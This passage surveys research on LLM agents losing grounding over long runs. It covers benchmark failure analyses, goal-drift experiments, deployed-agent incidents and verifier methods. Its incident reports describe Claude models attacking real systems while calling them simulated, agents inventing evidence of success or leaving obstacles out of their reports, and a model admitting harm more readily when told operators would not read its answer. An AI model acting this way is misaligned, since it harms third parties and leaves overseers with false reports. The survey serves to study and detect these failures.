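Wang and colleagues found that agents sometimes fail to use an observation they have just received. They collected cases of neglect without comparing early steps with late ones, so their results do not give a rate of neglect at any stage or show that neglect becomes more common as a run goes on. Measuring a trend would require probing agents at early and late steps, and including cases where the agents handled a contradiction well.

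One of their results suggests that neglect doesn't require a long history. When they cut the history in the neglect cases to the last two turns, the agent still ignored the contradictory observation in 95% of them. With so little other text in the context, neither attention dilution nor a long accumulation of the agent's own statements can explain most of these cases. A single action and the expectation that came with it seem to be enough. Longer histories could still make neglect more common, but these cases can't show that because ALFWorld tasks are short, with expert solutions averaging about eight turns.

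Wang and colleagues also found that Estimate-Verify-Update brought larger relative improvements on harder ALFWorld tasks, which have more sub-goals and need longer runs. This could happen even if belief inertia were equally common at every step, because a constant improvement in reliability has a larger relative effect on longer tasks. For example, raising the success rate of each step from 97% to 98% would improve the chance of completing 5 steps by about 5% and the chance of completing 30 steps by about 36%.

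## Failures in recorded benchmark runs

The ALFWorld games in the belief experiments are too short for problems to build up slowly. Researchers have also labelled complete runs from longer benchmarks, noting where each failure began and what kind it was. These runs show failures as they normally arise, but nobody controlled what came before each failure, so one late in a run can have many causes besides lost grounding.

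### When the decisive error occurs

*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,184 failed runs on Terminal-Bench, where agents work through a computer's command line. The runs came from seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, each paired with three versions of the surrounding software. A model drafted labels marking each run's decisive error (the one that determined the failure) and what followed it. Two people then read each run and decided the final labels.

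| Event | Median step |
|---|---|
| Decisive error | 7 |
| Point after which the agent never recovers | about 12 |
| First visible sign of the error | about 16 |
| End of the run | 27 |

In one run, GPT-5 tried to enter a project's folder at step 2. The command failed without printing anything, and the agent took the empty output as a sign of success. It then built a website in the wrong folder and received no error message until step 23. The agent needed to run a second command to find out which folder it was in, since even a careful reading of the empty output would not have told it.

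*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in 95 failed runs by teams of agents, most of them answering research questions. The fault that led to the failure began at a median of 18% of the way through the run. A model assigned all the labels, and the researchers did not measure how often people would agree with it. It was told to record the earliest fault that led to the failure, which favours faults near the start of a run. Many of the runs were also short, with a median of 9 steps in the largest group.

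Early errors do not show that agents stay reliable later. A run that goes wrong for good at step 7 cannot do so again at step 70, and few runs last that long. If the risk of such an error were the same at every step and the median error came at step 7, the mean would be about step 10. Zhao and colleagues measured a mean of 12, which is close to what a constant risk would produce. To find out whether the risk rises, researchers would have to divide the number of these errors at each step by the number of runs still on track, including those that later succeeded.

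Failing agents also tend to keep working after the decisive error, which makes the error look earlier as a fraction of the run. Only 18% of the agents in the Terminal-Bench study stopped soon after recovery became impossible.

### How often agents misread or ignore what they see

Zhao and colleagues also labelled the cause of each decisive error. Four of their nine causes bear on grounding.

| Cause | Share of failed runs |
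|---|---|
| Acted on an assumption it had not verified | 30.7% |
| Misread a command's output or an error message | 4.4% |
| Continued despite evidence against its assumption | 4.1% |
| Acted before making a basic check | 3.7% |

Most of the other failures came from missing knowledge (24.0%), neglected requirements (14.9%), and limits of skill or problems in the environment (8.8% each).

Only the second and third causes, 8.5% in total, clearly involve an observation that the agent received and failed to use. An agent that acts on an unchecked assumption may never have made the relevant observation. The boundary is not sharp, though, because in one case labelled as an unverified assumption, the agent had misinterpreted an error message.

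These figures understate how often agents neglect evidence after the decisive error. Visible signs of error appeared in 72% of failed runs and 74% of successful ones. Among the runs with such signs, agents responded to at least one before recovery became impossible in 37% of the failed runs and 92% of the successful ones. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because agents that succeeded had the whole run to respond. In failed runs, the first sign typically appeared after recovery was no longer possible.

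In the study of agent teams, 68 of the 95 failed runs contained evidence against the error before the failure became apparent. In 41 of those runs no agent mentioned the evidence, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it but carried on. For example, an agent checking a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. Wang and colleagues looked only at failed runs, so their counts leave out cases where agents used such evidence and recovered. Recovery is common, since 71% of the successful Terminal-Bench runs contained at least one error that the agent overcame.

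Agents invented evidence to support a false claim of success in 26% of the failed Terminal-Bench runs. In 84% of these cases, they began inventing it at or after the point where the run could no longer recover. False reports would therefore cluster late in failing runs even if length had no effect on grounding. Some of these agents may have read the signs of failure correctly and then misreported them.

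The software that runs the agents can also produce an unsupported answer. Wang and colleagues searched a public collection that includes 58 failed runs by one team of agents. In 25 of them, a content filter stopped the run and the software then printed a final answer that no agent had written. Someone who read only the end of such a run would probably blame the agents.

When an agent works through a browser, an investigator also needs to know whether its view of the page was current. In an example from Wang and colleagues' *Long-Horizon Task Mirage* study, a page loads slowly and the agent proceeds as if it had reached Mark Johnson's profile. The browser still shows another user's profile, so the agent's next actions affect the wrong page. Gaur and Lane (2026) argue in *Signal-Driven Observation for Long-Horizon Web Agents* that existing diagnostic methods identify which action was wrong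 but not whether an outdated observation caused it.

Gaur and Lane propose a program that watches for a new web address, a newly visible menu or dialog, a failed action, or a change that the agent did not cause. A separate model would read the page only after one of these events and pass the relevant parts to the agent. The program's log would help an investigator distinguish a misread page from one that changed after the agent last looked. They have not tested the design. If the program missed a change, the agent would continue with an old view of the page.

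### Explanations that later evidence fails to dislodge

Some agents form a mistaken but fluent and self-consistent account of their situation, treat it as fact, and interpret new evidence to fit it. *Let It Go* calls this narrative lock-in. The paper's preliminary results, from four models on eight kinds of task, indicate that researchers can reproduce and measure this failure. Corrections from users and separate critic programs often do not end it. A critic that starts from the agent's account may inherit the same false premise.

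In one Terminal-Bench run, Gemini 2.5 Pro had to create a shared folder in a particular place. It tried to use `sudo`, a program that runs commands with administrator rights, and got an error message that `sudo` was not installed. The agent concluded that it lacked permission and built the folder somewhere else. It finished by correctly confirming the folder's access rules, even though the folder was in the wrong place.

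Replanning may not help if agents keep the mistaken belief that caused the problem. In the agent-team study, new plans typically changed the next action but kept the belief that had caused the loop, so the agents soon returned to it. No response to a fault fully removed the mistaken belief or faulty plan.

Lock-in can make late reasoning look ungrounded even though the agent settled on its explanation in the first few steps. Some persistence is rational if earlier evidence supports the explanation. To test whether lock-in strengthens with time, an experimenter could present the same contradiction soon after the agent forms the explanation, and again after the agent has repeated it for 50 steps without learning anything new.

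### Longer tasks and the mix of failures

HORIZON, the benchmark in the *Long-Horizon Task Mirage* study, varies task length. Wang and colleagues define a task's intrinsic horizon as the smallest number of useful actions that would complete it. Buying headphones for under $200 might have an intrinsic horizon of eight, even if an agent clicks the same broken button 50 times along the way. The researchers lengthened tasks either by inserting necessary steps, such as permission checks, or by joining several independent tasks.

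More than 3,100 runs tested GPT-5 and Claude 4 models on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. As tasks got longer, success generally declined slowly at first and then dropped sharply. The sharp drop came after little added length on web tasks, and later on database and operating-system tasks. On simulated robot tasks, even small extensions made performance much worse.

If each added part carried the same risk of failure, success would drop fastest at the start. With an 80% chance of success on each part, overall success would fall from 80% to 64% with the second part, but only from 33% to 26% with the sixth. A plateau followed by a collapse therefore suggests that the risk per part rose, perhaps because agents became less reliable or because the added parts were harder. The test sets do not settle which explanation is right, because each level keeps the tasks from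 the level below and adds longer ones, so any drop comes from the new tasks.

Wang and colleagues report that planning errors and memory failures come to dominate as tasks get longer. A model classified the failures, and it agreed well with a human annotator on a sample of 40 runs. But the study's main chart breaks failures down by domain, not by task length, so it does not show how quickly the mix of failures changes as tasks get longer.

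Part of such a shift would also follow from how the failure types are defined. Three of the seven (forgetting an earlier constraint, building on earlier mistakes, and losing information that no longer fits in the context) depend on earlier steps. They can hardly occur in a two-step task, so their share should rise with task length even if the agent handled each new observation equally well.

### Fewer steps late in a data analysis

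*LongDS-Bench* (Xu, Lu et al., 2026) tested agents on 68 data-analysis tasks with an average of 33 user requests each. The agents wrote code in a notebook that kept its variables between requests. A user might redefine a measure, try another definition for one request only, or return to an earlier version of the analysis. The best of five models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 48% of requests correctly. Across the models, accuracy fell by nearly 47 percentage points between the first and last tenths of a task.

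Late requests are harder, however. Models answered 44% of requests correctly when these set up something new, but only 22% when they required a return to an earlier version, which cannot happen at the start of a run. Errors also carry over from previous requests, and these were the largest category of long-horizon failure, more common than failures to recall relevant information. A fairer measure of decline would use equally difficult questions early and late, none of which depend on previous answers.

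Agents also took 4.3 fewer steps per request late in a task, a large drop given that the five models averaged about 3.7 steps per request overall. Xu and colleagues interpret the drop as less exploration and verification, which would leave early mistakes undiscovered.

But doing less as a task proceeds can be efficient, because the first requests involve loading files and building tables that later requests reuse. Checks may also become less useful over time. Suppose a new table has a 10% chance of being wrong and 30 later requests depend on it. Checking it would prevent errors in three requests on average. Near the end, a table that has already passed several checks might have a 2% chance of being wrong, with three requests left, so another check would prevent errors in only 0.06 requests on average. Taking more steps also didn't guarantee better results. Claude Sonnet 4.6 took about two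 and a half times as many steps as GPT-5.4 and was slightly less accurate.

The number of steps therefore cannot show whether agents had become careless. To test this, an experimenter could alter a saved table early in some runs and late in others, leave equally visible signs of the change, and see whether agents noticed late changes less often.

In a different experiment, Xu and colleagues cleared the notebook's variables once during a task. GPT-5.4 kept the full conversation, so it could rebuild what it needed. The researchers used a formula to choose which of four candidate requests to reset at, and for a task of average length it always selects request 15. They then compared accuracy on the remaining requests with accuracy in a run that had no reset.

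The reset slightly raised scores on tasks where the uninterrupted run had scored below 70%, and substantially lowered them on tasks where it had scored higher. Xu and colleagues conclude that a reset removes corrupted results from a weak run but destroys useful work in a strong one.

Chance could produce some of this pattern, because the researchers grouped tasks by the score of the uninterrupted run and then measured the change from that same score. A run that did unusually well by luck will tend to do worse the next time, with or without a reset. If two runs have equally variable scores with a correlation of *ρ*, the correlation between the first score and the change is

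−√((1 − *ρ*)/2)

With *ρ* = 0.8, this is about −0.32 even if the reset does nothing. Repeating the uninterrupted run would show how much of the effect comes from the reset.

Even a real benefit would not show that the agent had lost grounding, because reusing a faulty table is like copying the wrong spreadsheet figure in the earlier expense claim example.

### Giving up during long searches

Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, studied four open models on three benchmarks of difficult research questions. "Context rot" is a common name for worsening performance as the context grows. In longer runs, accuracy fell sharply, and agents more often gave up or offered a wrong answer while admitting doubt, well before they ran out of context. Xia and colleagues call these two outcomes inconclusive search failures. Wrong answers in short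 runs were more often confident.

An agent that reports it could not verify a detail has registered what its searches failed to find, which is evidence against one form of lost grounding. But it may also be giving up too soon because its history of failed attempts leads it to expect another failure. Asking agents to continue, up to twice per run, barely helped. On the benchmark BrowseComp, inconclusive failures by Qwen3.5-397B fell only from 53.4% to 53.0%.

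Longer runs also tend to involve harder questions, which can make behaviour seem to worsen with length when it doesn't. Suppose an agent overlooks a useful result in 2% of steps on easy questions and 6% of steps on hard ones, at every stage of a run. If half the runs are easy and end at step 30, while the rest continue to step 90, the overall rate rises from 4% to 6% after step 30 because only the hard runs remain.

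Xia and colleagues partly addressed this by running each question five times. Even on questions that a model usually answered correctly, many of its failed runs ended inconclusively, so these failures were not confined to questions beyond its ability. The researchers also used a model to label steps that showed repeated failure or no progress. Inconclusive endings were generally more common in runs with a larger share of these steps, when comparing runs of similar length, and in longer runs, when comparing runs with a similar share. These comparisons still mix questions of different difficulty, so a run may have more failed steps because its question is harder.

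They then tested seven ways of limiting the context. Three summarized the history at different moments, three deleted old tool results (one also added summaries), and one gave parts of the search to sub-agents that returned only their conclusions. The table shows some of the results for Qwen3.5-397B on BrowseComp.

| Method | Correct | Inconclusive failure | No answer | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
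| Full history | 35.0% | 53.4% | 0% | 22 |
| Summary at 64,000 tokens | 45.0% | 20.2% | 16.0% | 42 |
| Summary at 32,000 tokens | 46.6% | 2.4% | 38.0% | 58 |
| Sub-agents | 54.0% | 6.4% | 30.4% | 57 |

Summarizing at 32,000 tokens almost eliminated inconclusive failures, but accuracy rose by much less than those failures fell. An increase in runs that ended without an answer accounted for most of the difference. Summarizing mainly kept agents searching, so the gains do not show that they read each new result better. Sub-agents worked best for Qwen, while GLM-4.7 did better with summaries.

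An agent's expressed doubt can still be useful. When Xia and colleagues ran each question eight times and discarded the runs in which the agent gave up or expressed doubt, average accuracy rose by 2.6 to 4.9 points, depending on how they chose among the remaining answers.

### Goal drift

Experiments on goal drift test whether an agent keeps to its assigned goal. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025), four models managed a simulated stock portfolio. Each model was told either to maximize profit or to minimize carbon emissions, and no stock served both goals. In some runs, emails and news articles put pressure on the model to pursue the other goal. In others, it was instructed to pursue profit for a while and then return to reducing emissions.

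One of the two drift scores compares the agent's purchases with those in a run without pressure or a temporary goal. If the agent invests 80% of its budget in line with its goal in the ordinary run and 60% in the test, the score is 0.2. The other score counts stocks the agent still holds but should have sold after switching back to its original goal.

All four models drifted in at least some settings, and drift generally increased with the length of the temporary phase. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 simulated quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet always bought the right stocks after the switch, even after 64 quarters and about 90,000 tokens. But in the hardest condition, it often failed to sell the old ones.

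Arike and colleagues then changed the history to find the cause of the drift. Replacing the temporary phase with an equally long block of one repeated token produced much less drift in most cases, so distance from the instructions was probably not the main cause. Clearing the history while keeping the portfolio removed the upward trend, which suggests that the record of earlier actions mattered more than the complexity of the holdings.

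In another test, Arike and colleagues replaced the agent's earlier replies and tool calls with random strings. Drift scores rose as the strings accumulated, which is consistent with agents copying patterns more readily late in the context. But an agent that copies random strings makes no purchases and so receives the maximum drift score. The test therefore measures copying, not attraction to another goal. Most of the correlations between this copying and the original drift were not statistically significant, and they call the evidence only suggestive.

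Newer models resist ordinary pressure much better. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) found almost no drift over 30 quarters in models such as GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B. When these models took over from GPT-4o mini after it had already drifted, several continued its course, and only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the takeover tests. After a takeover in the switching task, many models invested new money correctly but kept the old stocks. Drift was generally higher after a temporary phase of 32 quarters than after one of 16.

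A model's own history can have the same effect. Menon and colleagues reversed the goal in the instructions after 15 quarters. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept to the old goal, while the GPT and Gemini models and Claude's reasoning version switched to the new one. The setting also matters, as most models recovered after they took over a simulated emergency room and had to order a queue of patients.

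These experiments measure adherence to a goal, not grounding. An agent can drift while reading every observation correctly, as in the expense claim example. Arike and colleagues suggest that agents under steady pressure can keep to their goal by repeating their first choices. An agent that did this would have a drift score of zero even if it never read the new prices.

The replacement test distinguishes keeping to a goal from staying grounded. An agent that keeps to its goal should make the same purchases if an experimenter swaps a persuasive email for a neutral one. A grounded agent that is maximizing profit should change which of two stocks it buys if the experimenter swaps their expected profits. The same simulation would test grounding if the experimenter made this second swap at quarter 2 and again at quarter 30.

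## Reports from long-running and deployed agents

Developers have published accounts of what went wrong when agents ran for days or weeks, in a few cases while connected to real websites and real people. Like case reports in medicine, these accounts establish that a failure can happen. They are weak evidence of how common such failures are, because people write up the most striking ones, and most accounts include no comparison that could identify a cause.

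### Three cases from 2025

Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes an agent that finished the game Pokémon Blue after 813 hours. The agent was Gemini 2.5 Pro running in software built by Joel Zhang, an independent developer. In the game, a thirsty guard blocks the way until the player brings a drink from a vending machine. In later remakes, the guard wants tea, an item that does not exist in the original. The agent came to believe several times that it needed the tea and spent many hours looking for it or trying to hand it over.

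The belief came from the model's prior, because nothing in the original game mentions tea. No single observation contradicted it, so the main evidence against it was hours of failure. Google does not say when in the run the belief arose.

The software made such beliefs hard to correct. Every 100 turns it replaced the record of actions with a summary, and every 1,000 turns it condensed the summaries. The agent also kept a written list of goals. Once a false belief had entered the goals and summaries, it could remain there after the observations that would have exposed it were gone. Google calls this context poisoning and reports that it could take a very long time to undo. A second instance of Gemini reviewed the run every 25 turns and tried to point out hallucinations, but it read the same context and sometimes contributed to the agent's fixations.

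For a second run, Zhang prompted the model to play as a newcomer and disregard what it knew about the game. The agent finished in 406.5 hours and avoided several of the earlier false beliefs, which suggests that knowledge from training had caused some of them. The second run also used a newer version of the model and the finished software, so the prompt may not explain much of the speed.

Google also noticed that when the context grew well beyond 100,000 tokens, the agent tended to repeat actions from its history instead of making new plans. This fits the copying explanation described earlier, but Google calls the observation anecdotal, and an agent stuck on a hard puzzle might repeat itself even when the context is short.

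In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Backlund and Petersson of Andon Labs had models run a simulated vending-machine business. Every model had some runs that derailed. In one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet assumed that its orders had arrived before they had. When it could not stock the machine, it decided the business had failed and declared it closed, then tried to report the continuing $2 daily fee to the FBI. The agent had received the errors and the charges, but it interpreted them to fit its mistake. That run lasted only about 18 simulated days. Backlund and Petersson found no clear correlation between when runs failed and when the context filled up, which is evidence against a full context being the main cause.

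Anthropic's Project Vend put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in the company's office for about a month in 2025. Partway through, the agent described a conversation about restocking with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist, and it reacted badly when a real employee corrected it. The next day it told customers that it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blazer and tie. Its notes then recorded a meeting with Anthropic's security staff that never took place. The agent then returned to normal and continued to run the shop, a recovery that a steady loss of grounding would not produce. Anthropic could not explain what had started or ended the episode.

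Newer models do much better at running such businesses. In the second version of Vending-Bench, Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, turned $500 into an average of about $8,000 over a simulated year. However, a final balance doesn't show whether an agent misread some observations along the way.

### Real systems taken for simulated ones

The 2026 reports are more informative because investigators replayed the runs with changes. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during security exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. The runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

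In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 reached the real internet around action 30 of 1,881. It later published malicious software in a public repository, but in its reasoning it kept describing the internet as simulated. When outside security companies' scanners installed the software, the model treated them as scripted actors in the exercise.

To test whether the model could have recognized that it was dealing with real systems, Anthropic showed each tool result from the run to a fresh instance of Mythos 5 and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The fresh instances judged 79% of the results to be real. In its reasoning during the run, the model clearly treated about 1% of the results as signs of the real internet, described 72% as part of the simulation, and did not address the question for the other 27%.

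The model could therefore recognize the evidence, as the fresh judge in the robot-arm study could. But the fresh instances had not read the instructions saying that the exercise had no internet access, and an agent that trusted those instructions had some reason to discount what it saw. Suppose the agent was initially 99% sure that the internet was simulated, and each result was three times as likely if the internet was real. One result would lower the probability of a simulation only to 97%, but five independent results would lower it to 29%.

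The results were not fully independent, because a sufficiently elaborate simulation would produce all of them. This makes the simulation hypothesis hard to refute, and Mythos 5 relied on it. After finding many real domains, it called its surroundings "a very elaborate simulated-internet environment". It never tested the hypothesis systematically.

Training may have made the simulation hypothesis seem more plausible. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's reinforcement learning episodes, the model reasoned that it was in a simulation while behaving recklessly or dishonestly. These episodes were concentrated in computer-use tasks with fake websites and applications, where this belief was correct. Anthropic did not find a definite root cause in the model's training.

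### How the answers changed over the run

Anthropic also paused the record of the Mythos 5 run at many points to ask the model whether its actions might affect real systems. The values in the table are approximate.

| Stage of the run | Answers that acknowledged a real-world effect |
|---|---|
| Soon after action 70, when the model committed to its plan | 88% at the peak |
| Up to action 170 | 60% |
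| Action 250 | 15% |
| Actions 250 to 870 | 5–25% |
| Actions 870 to 1,690, after the software first summarized the history | Near 0% |
| After action 1,690, when it summarized the history again | 40%, then 30% |

This looks like a loss of grounding, and it spans far more steps than the belief experiments in ALFWorld. But most of the decline happened between actions 170 and 250, in the first seventh of the run, and it partly reversed near the end. Context length alone does not explain this pattern, because both summaries shortened the context, yet acknowledgement fell after the first and rose after the second. The contents of the summaries may have mattered more. For instance, if the first recorded the simulation as a fact, the model would no longer have had the evidence to check it.

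A test of grounding should also hold the evidence constant, but in this comparison the model was doing different things and had different results available at different stages. And what the model discloses when questioned may differ from what it has concluded.

### Whether the mistaken belief caused the conduct

If Mythos 5 attacked real systems because it thought they were simulated, clearer evidence that they were real should have stopped it. Anthropic tested this by editing what the models saw and letting them continue. The table includes two other incidents. In one, an internal research model attacked strangers' systems until action 1,238, when it recognized a real company's name and stopped. In the other, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company whose name resembled that of its fictional target.

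| Model and stage | Change to the record | Replays that continued, without and with the change |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, action 67 | Signs that the internet was real | About 45% in both |
| Internal model, action 1,238 | An invented name in place of the real company's | 94.5%, 100% |
| Opus 4.7, after action 1,800 | A record showing a long-established business | 69%, 67% |
| Opus 4.7, after action 1,800 | A notice that access was not permitted | 69%, 23% |

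What counts as continuing differs somewhat between the models, so the rows are only roughly comparable.

With the added signs, the share of replays in which Mythos 5 wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model was as likely as before to act outside the exercise. Anthropic calls this recklessness, as the model had noticed the evidence and continued anyway. A more explicit edit, a line stating that the host was live on the public internet, stopped the model from publishing the software by its original route in every replay, although in 22% of them it looked for a simulated way to do so.

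The internal model stopped in only 5.5% of replays from the same point, so its original decision to stop was lucky. When Anthropic began the model's reasoning with a statement that the company was real, the model stopped every time. So the model reliably acted on this fact once it was in its reasoning, but seldom concluded it from the observation alone.

Opus 4.7 had correctly written that its target was a real company, but it assumed that the company had agreed to take part. Further evidence that the business was real therefore made no difference, while a notice about permission changed its behaviour substantially, by 0.46 on the replacement test. The percentages are consistent with 48 replays per condition, which would give a 95% interval of roughly 0.3 to 0.6. This is good evidence that an agent can still respond to a relevant new tool result after 1,800 actions. Anthropic did not insert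 the same notice early in a run, so the response could still have been weaker than at the start.

Mistaking a real system for a simulated one therefore explains only part of the agents' behavior. Opus 4.7 never made that mistake. Mythos 5 continued after writing that its target might be real, and held back only after an explicit statement.

Such conduct has also occurred without a configuration error. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave agents internet access in a security test, and some of them took unsanctioned action against real people and organizations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports such actions in nine of 43 runs by Mythos 5. That count does not show whether the model recognized that its targets were real.

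Another Anthropic experiment suggests that a model's recent activity can weaken the effect of new input. Anthropic inserted a user message reminding Mythos 5 that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Without a reminder, the model never stopped. It stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing in its context, in 55% when one of its own turns followed the reminder, and in 40% when three did.

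Three turns add little text to a long run, so dilution is an unlikely explanation. More plausibly, the model copied the pattern in those turns, which showed it continuing its attack straight after the reminder. The reminder was also an instruction rather than an observation, so the result concerns obedience as much as grounding.

Newer models behaved better in a simulated version of the exercise. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models took such actions only after stating that the environment was simulated. They were right in this test, which makes their reasoning harder to fault.

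### Failing to register and failing to report

An agent's final message may omit a problem because the agent never registered it, or because the agent registered it and left it out. In the first case, the agent's later actions should look as if the problem did not exist. Suppose an agent has to update a budget from a file that is missing. If it searches other folders and then uses last year's figures, it has registered that the file is missing, even if its report never mentions the substitution. If it instead cites figures "from the file", its actions alone may not show whether it overlooked the missing file or knowingly invented the figures.

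OpenAI's November 2026 announcement *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes omissions of this kind. In two tests, the new models failed more often than GPT-6 Astra to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex substantially reduced the omissions. An instruction to report problems should help most when the agent already has the problem on record, so the reduction suggests that the agents failed to report problems rather than failed to notice them. But the instruction might also make the agent look back and notice an error it had missed. The omission rate alone supports neither explanation, and it does not show whether omissions become more common late in a run.

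Some evidence from the Mythos 5 run suggests that the model registered possible harm but didn't report it. The model acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers to ordinary follow-up questions, and in 27% when the question was described as a private note that no operator would read. If it had simply not registered the evidence, the audience should have made no difference. Anthropic also used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into sentences. In 44 of the 234 actions where the model's reasoning called the environment simulated, the tool translated the internal activity as a sign that the environment was real. The tool's output can be false, and Anthropic treats this result as only weak evidence. Even with the private note, most answers denied any harm, so reluctance to admit it is at most part of the explanation.

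Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes less serious cases. It groups them into four categories by what the model did, such as exploiting a software flaw, submitting a sensitive form or getting around a restriction on data. None of the categories requires the model to have mistaken a real system for a simulated one. A model that works around a limit in its own tool has evidently detected the limit, so those cases are poor examples of lost grounding.

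Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5, assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen webpages, submitted a false tip about an unsolved killing through a police webpage. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description", although the page contained no description. Nothing the model had observed supported the claim, but it may have been producing sample text for a form without believing the claim or misreading the page. The published account gives no evidence that the model failed to register or report what it observed, and it does not link the false claim to the length of the run.

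## Detecting ungrounded claims by checking them against the record

Anyone who compared Claude Haiku 4.5's police tip with the webpage could have seen that the page didn't support it. An overseer can check an agent's reasoning the same way, one factual statement at a time, without rerunning the agent or inspecting the model's internals. The method is weakest when ungrounded statements are plausible or rare, and they are often both.

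### Checking one claim

The overseer first separates factual claims from plans and questions. "The total is $421" is a claim, while "next I'll open the form" is not. The overseer then looks for the observation that should support each claim and gives the claim one of four labels:

- **Supported:** an observation shows that the claim is true, and nothing later reverses it.
- **Contradicted:** an observation shows that the claim is false.
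- **Outdated:** an earlier observation supported the claim, but the situation has since changed.
- **Unsupported:** no observation settles the matter.

A claim should be checked only against observations the agent had received by the time it made the claim. *Where Search Agents Go Off the Rails* (Jeon, Yoo and Lee, 2026) applies this rule to search agents by comparing each claim with the documents retrieved up to that point. The agent's own earlier statements should not count as evidence, because an agent that had made the same mistake five times would then appear to have five pieces of evidence for it. The instructions for a reviewing model in *Trajectory-Level Speculation with Semantic Verification for Tool-Using Agents* (2026) include the rule that "assistant hypotheses and review notes are not factual evidence".

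Suppose an agent is filling in an expense claim and writes at step 140, "I have submitted the form, so I can close the browser." If that is true, the screen should have shown a confirmation at some point. The overseer starts by checking the last screenshot the agent received before step 140.

| Last screenshot | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A confirmation page with a reference number | Supported | The website accepted the form |
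| The form, with "Receipt missing" in red | Contradicted | The website rejected the form |
| The claim marked "Draft", after a confirmation at step 132 | Outdated | The agent reopened the claim to change a figure |
| The form, with a loading symbol | Unsupported | The submission may or may not have gone through |
| The website's home page | Not yet clear | The overseer has to find the screenshot taken just after the click |

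A claim that the record contradicts may reflect observational neglect, because the agent had the evidence. An unsupported claim suggests that the agent relied on its prior for something it never checked, though the claim may be true. Even a supported claim can be ungrounded, if the agent would have written the same sentence whatever the screen showed. Detecting this requires replaying the step with a different screen.

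Some claims need several observations to support them. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, give the example of an agent that has to find the highest-ranked ice hockey team in a conference but checks only one of its divisions. The agent read the page correctly, but a page covering one division doesn't support a conclusion about the whole conference. A lack of evidence can also support a claim. If no page of a business's website offers booking, the agent can reasonably report that online booking is unavailable.

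Repeated claims need separate treatment, because an overseer who counted every repetition would find more and more ungrounded statements late in a run, even if the agent had made only one mistake. *Open-OmniCoach* (2026), which covers agents that analyse video, audits new and revised claims, but audits repeated claims only if the evidence contradicts them.

### Conditions that code can test

An action can also imply a factual claim. Running the command `python reproduce.py` assumes that a file with that name exists in the current folder. Shan, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *StateMirror*, built a program that tests such assumptions before a coding agent's action runs. If φ(*a*) is the set of conditions that action *a* requires, the program looks for the conditions that are false in the current state *s*:

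*H*(*a*, *s*) = {*p* ∈ φ(*a*) : *p* is false in *s*}

StateMirror extracts the conditions from the command and any Python code the command runs. It then checks the agent's files to see, for example, whether a folder exists or a module contains a certain function. If any condition is false, it warns the agent. If the check is inconclusive, it lets the action through.

Shan and colleagues tested StateMirror on 2,508 actions from failed runs by four coding agents. Experts had labelled each action as valid or invalid. StateMirror caught 1,011 of the 1,401 invalid actions and wrongly flagged 64 of the 1,107 valid ones. Its precision (the share of its flags that were right) was 0.940, its recall (the share of invalid actions it caught) was 0.722, and its F1 score, which combines the two, was 0.817.

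The best of three model judges had an F1 score of 0.604. A program that flagged every action would have scored 0.717, because 56% of the actions were invalid. The judges worked from a condensed description of the files, whereas StateMirror could inspect the files themselves.

Shan and colleagues measured how common invalid tool calls are by having people label candidate errors from 4,398 other runs. At least one invalid call occurred in 46.6% of failed runs and 32.3% of successful ones. Part of this gap arises because failed runs were longer, averaging 30 actions compared with 16. Per action, the rates were 8.2% in failed runs and 6.2% in successful ones. They did not compare early actions with late ones. An invalid call also doesn't always mean the agent ignored something it had observed, since it may never have looked in the folder.

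About three quarters of StateMirror's misses occurred because it failed to extract the relevant condition or reconstruct the file it needed. More fundamentally, it checks only whether an action can run. If an agent reads a report of two failed tests, writes that all tests passed and saves its changes, StateMirror lets the save through because the command is valid. The environment would usually return an error for an invalid call even without StateMirror, but it returns none for a plausible false claim followed by a valid action.

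A trial on 79 tasks suggests that the errors StateMirror catches mostly slow the agent down. Blocking invalid calls reduced the agent's running time by 15.8% and its token use by 11.8%, but it solved 48 tasks either way.

### Comparing claims with documents and screens

Catching plausible false claims requires checking their content. Jeon and colleagues' method, GraphRail, uses a model to turn the question, the retrieved documents and the agent's claims into short statements with a subject, a relation and an object. It then compares these statements using fixed rules. If a document lists a different director for a film than the agent does, the claim conflicts with the evidence. If no document lists a director, the claim is unsupported. GraphRail also marks evidence that the agent retrieved but did not use.

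On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, one version of GraphRail caught 96.0% of errors with 58.1% precision. GPT-4.1-mini, acting as a judge, caught 56.2% with 82.8% precision. GraphRail's high recall is less impressive because it also flagged many more sound runs than the judge did. In a hand-checked sample, 54.8% of HotpotQA runs contained an error. If the test had the same mix, GraphRail flagged about 84% of the sound runs, compared with about 14% for the judge.

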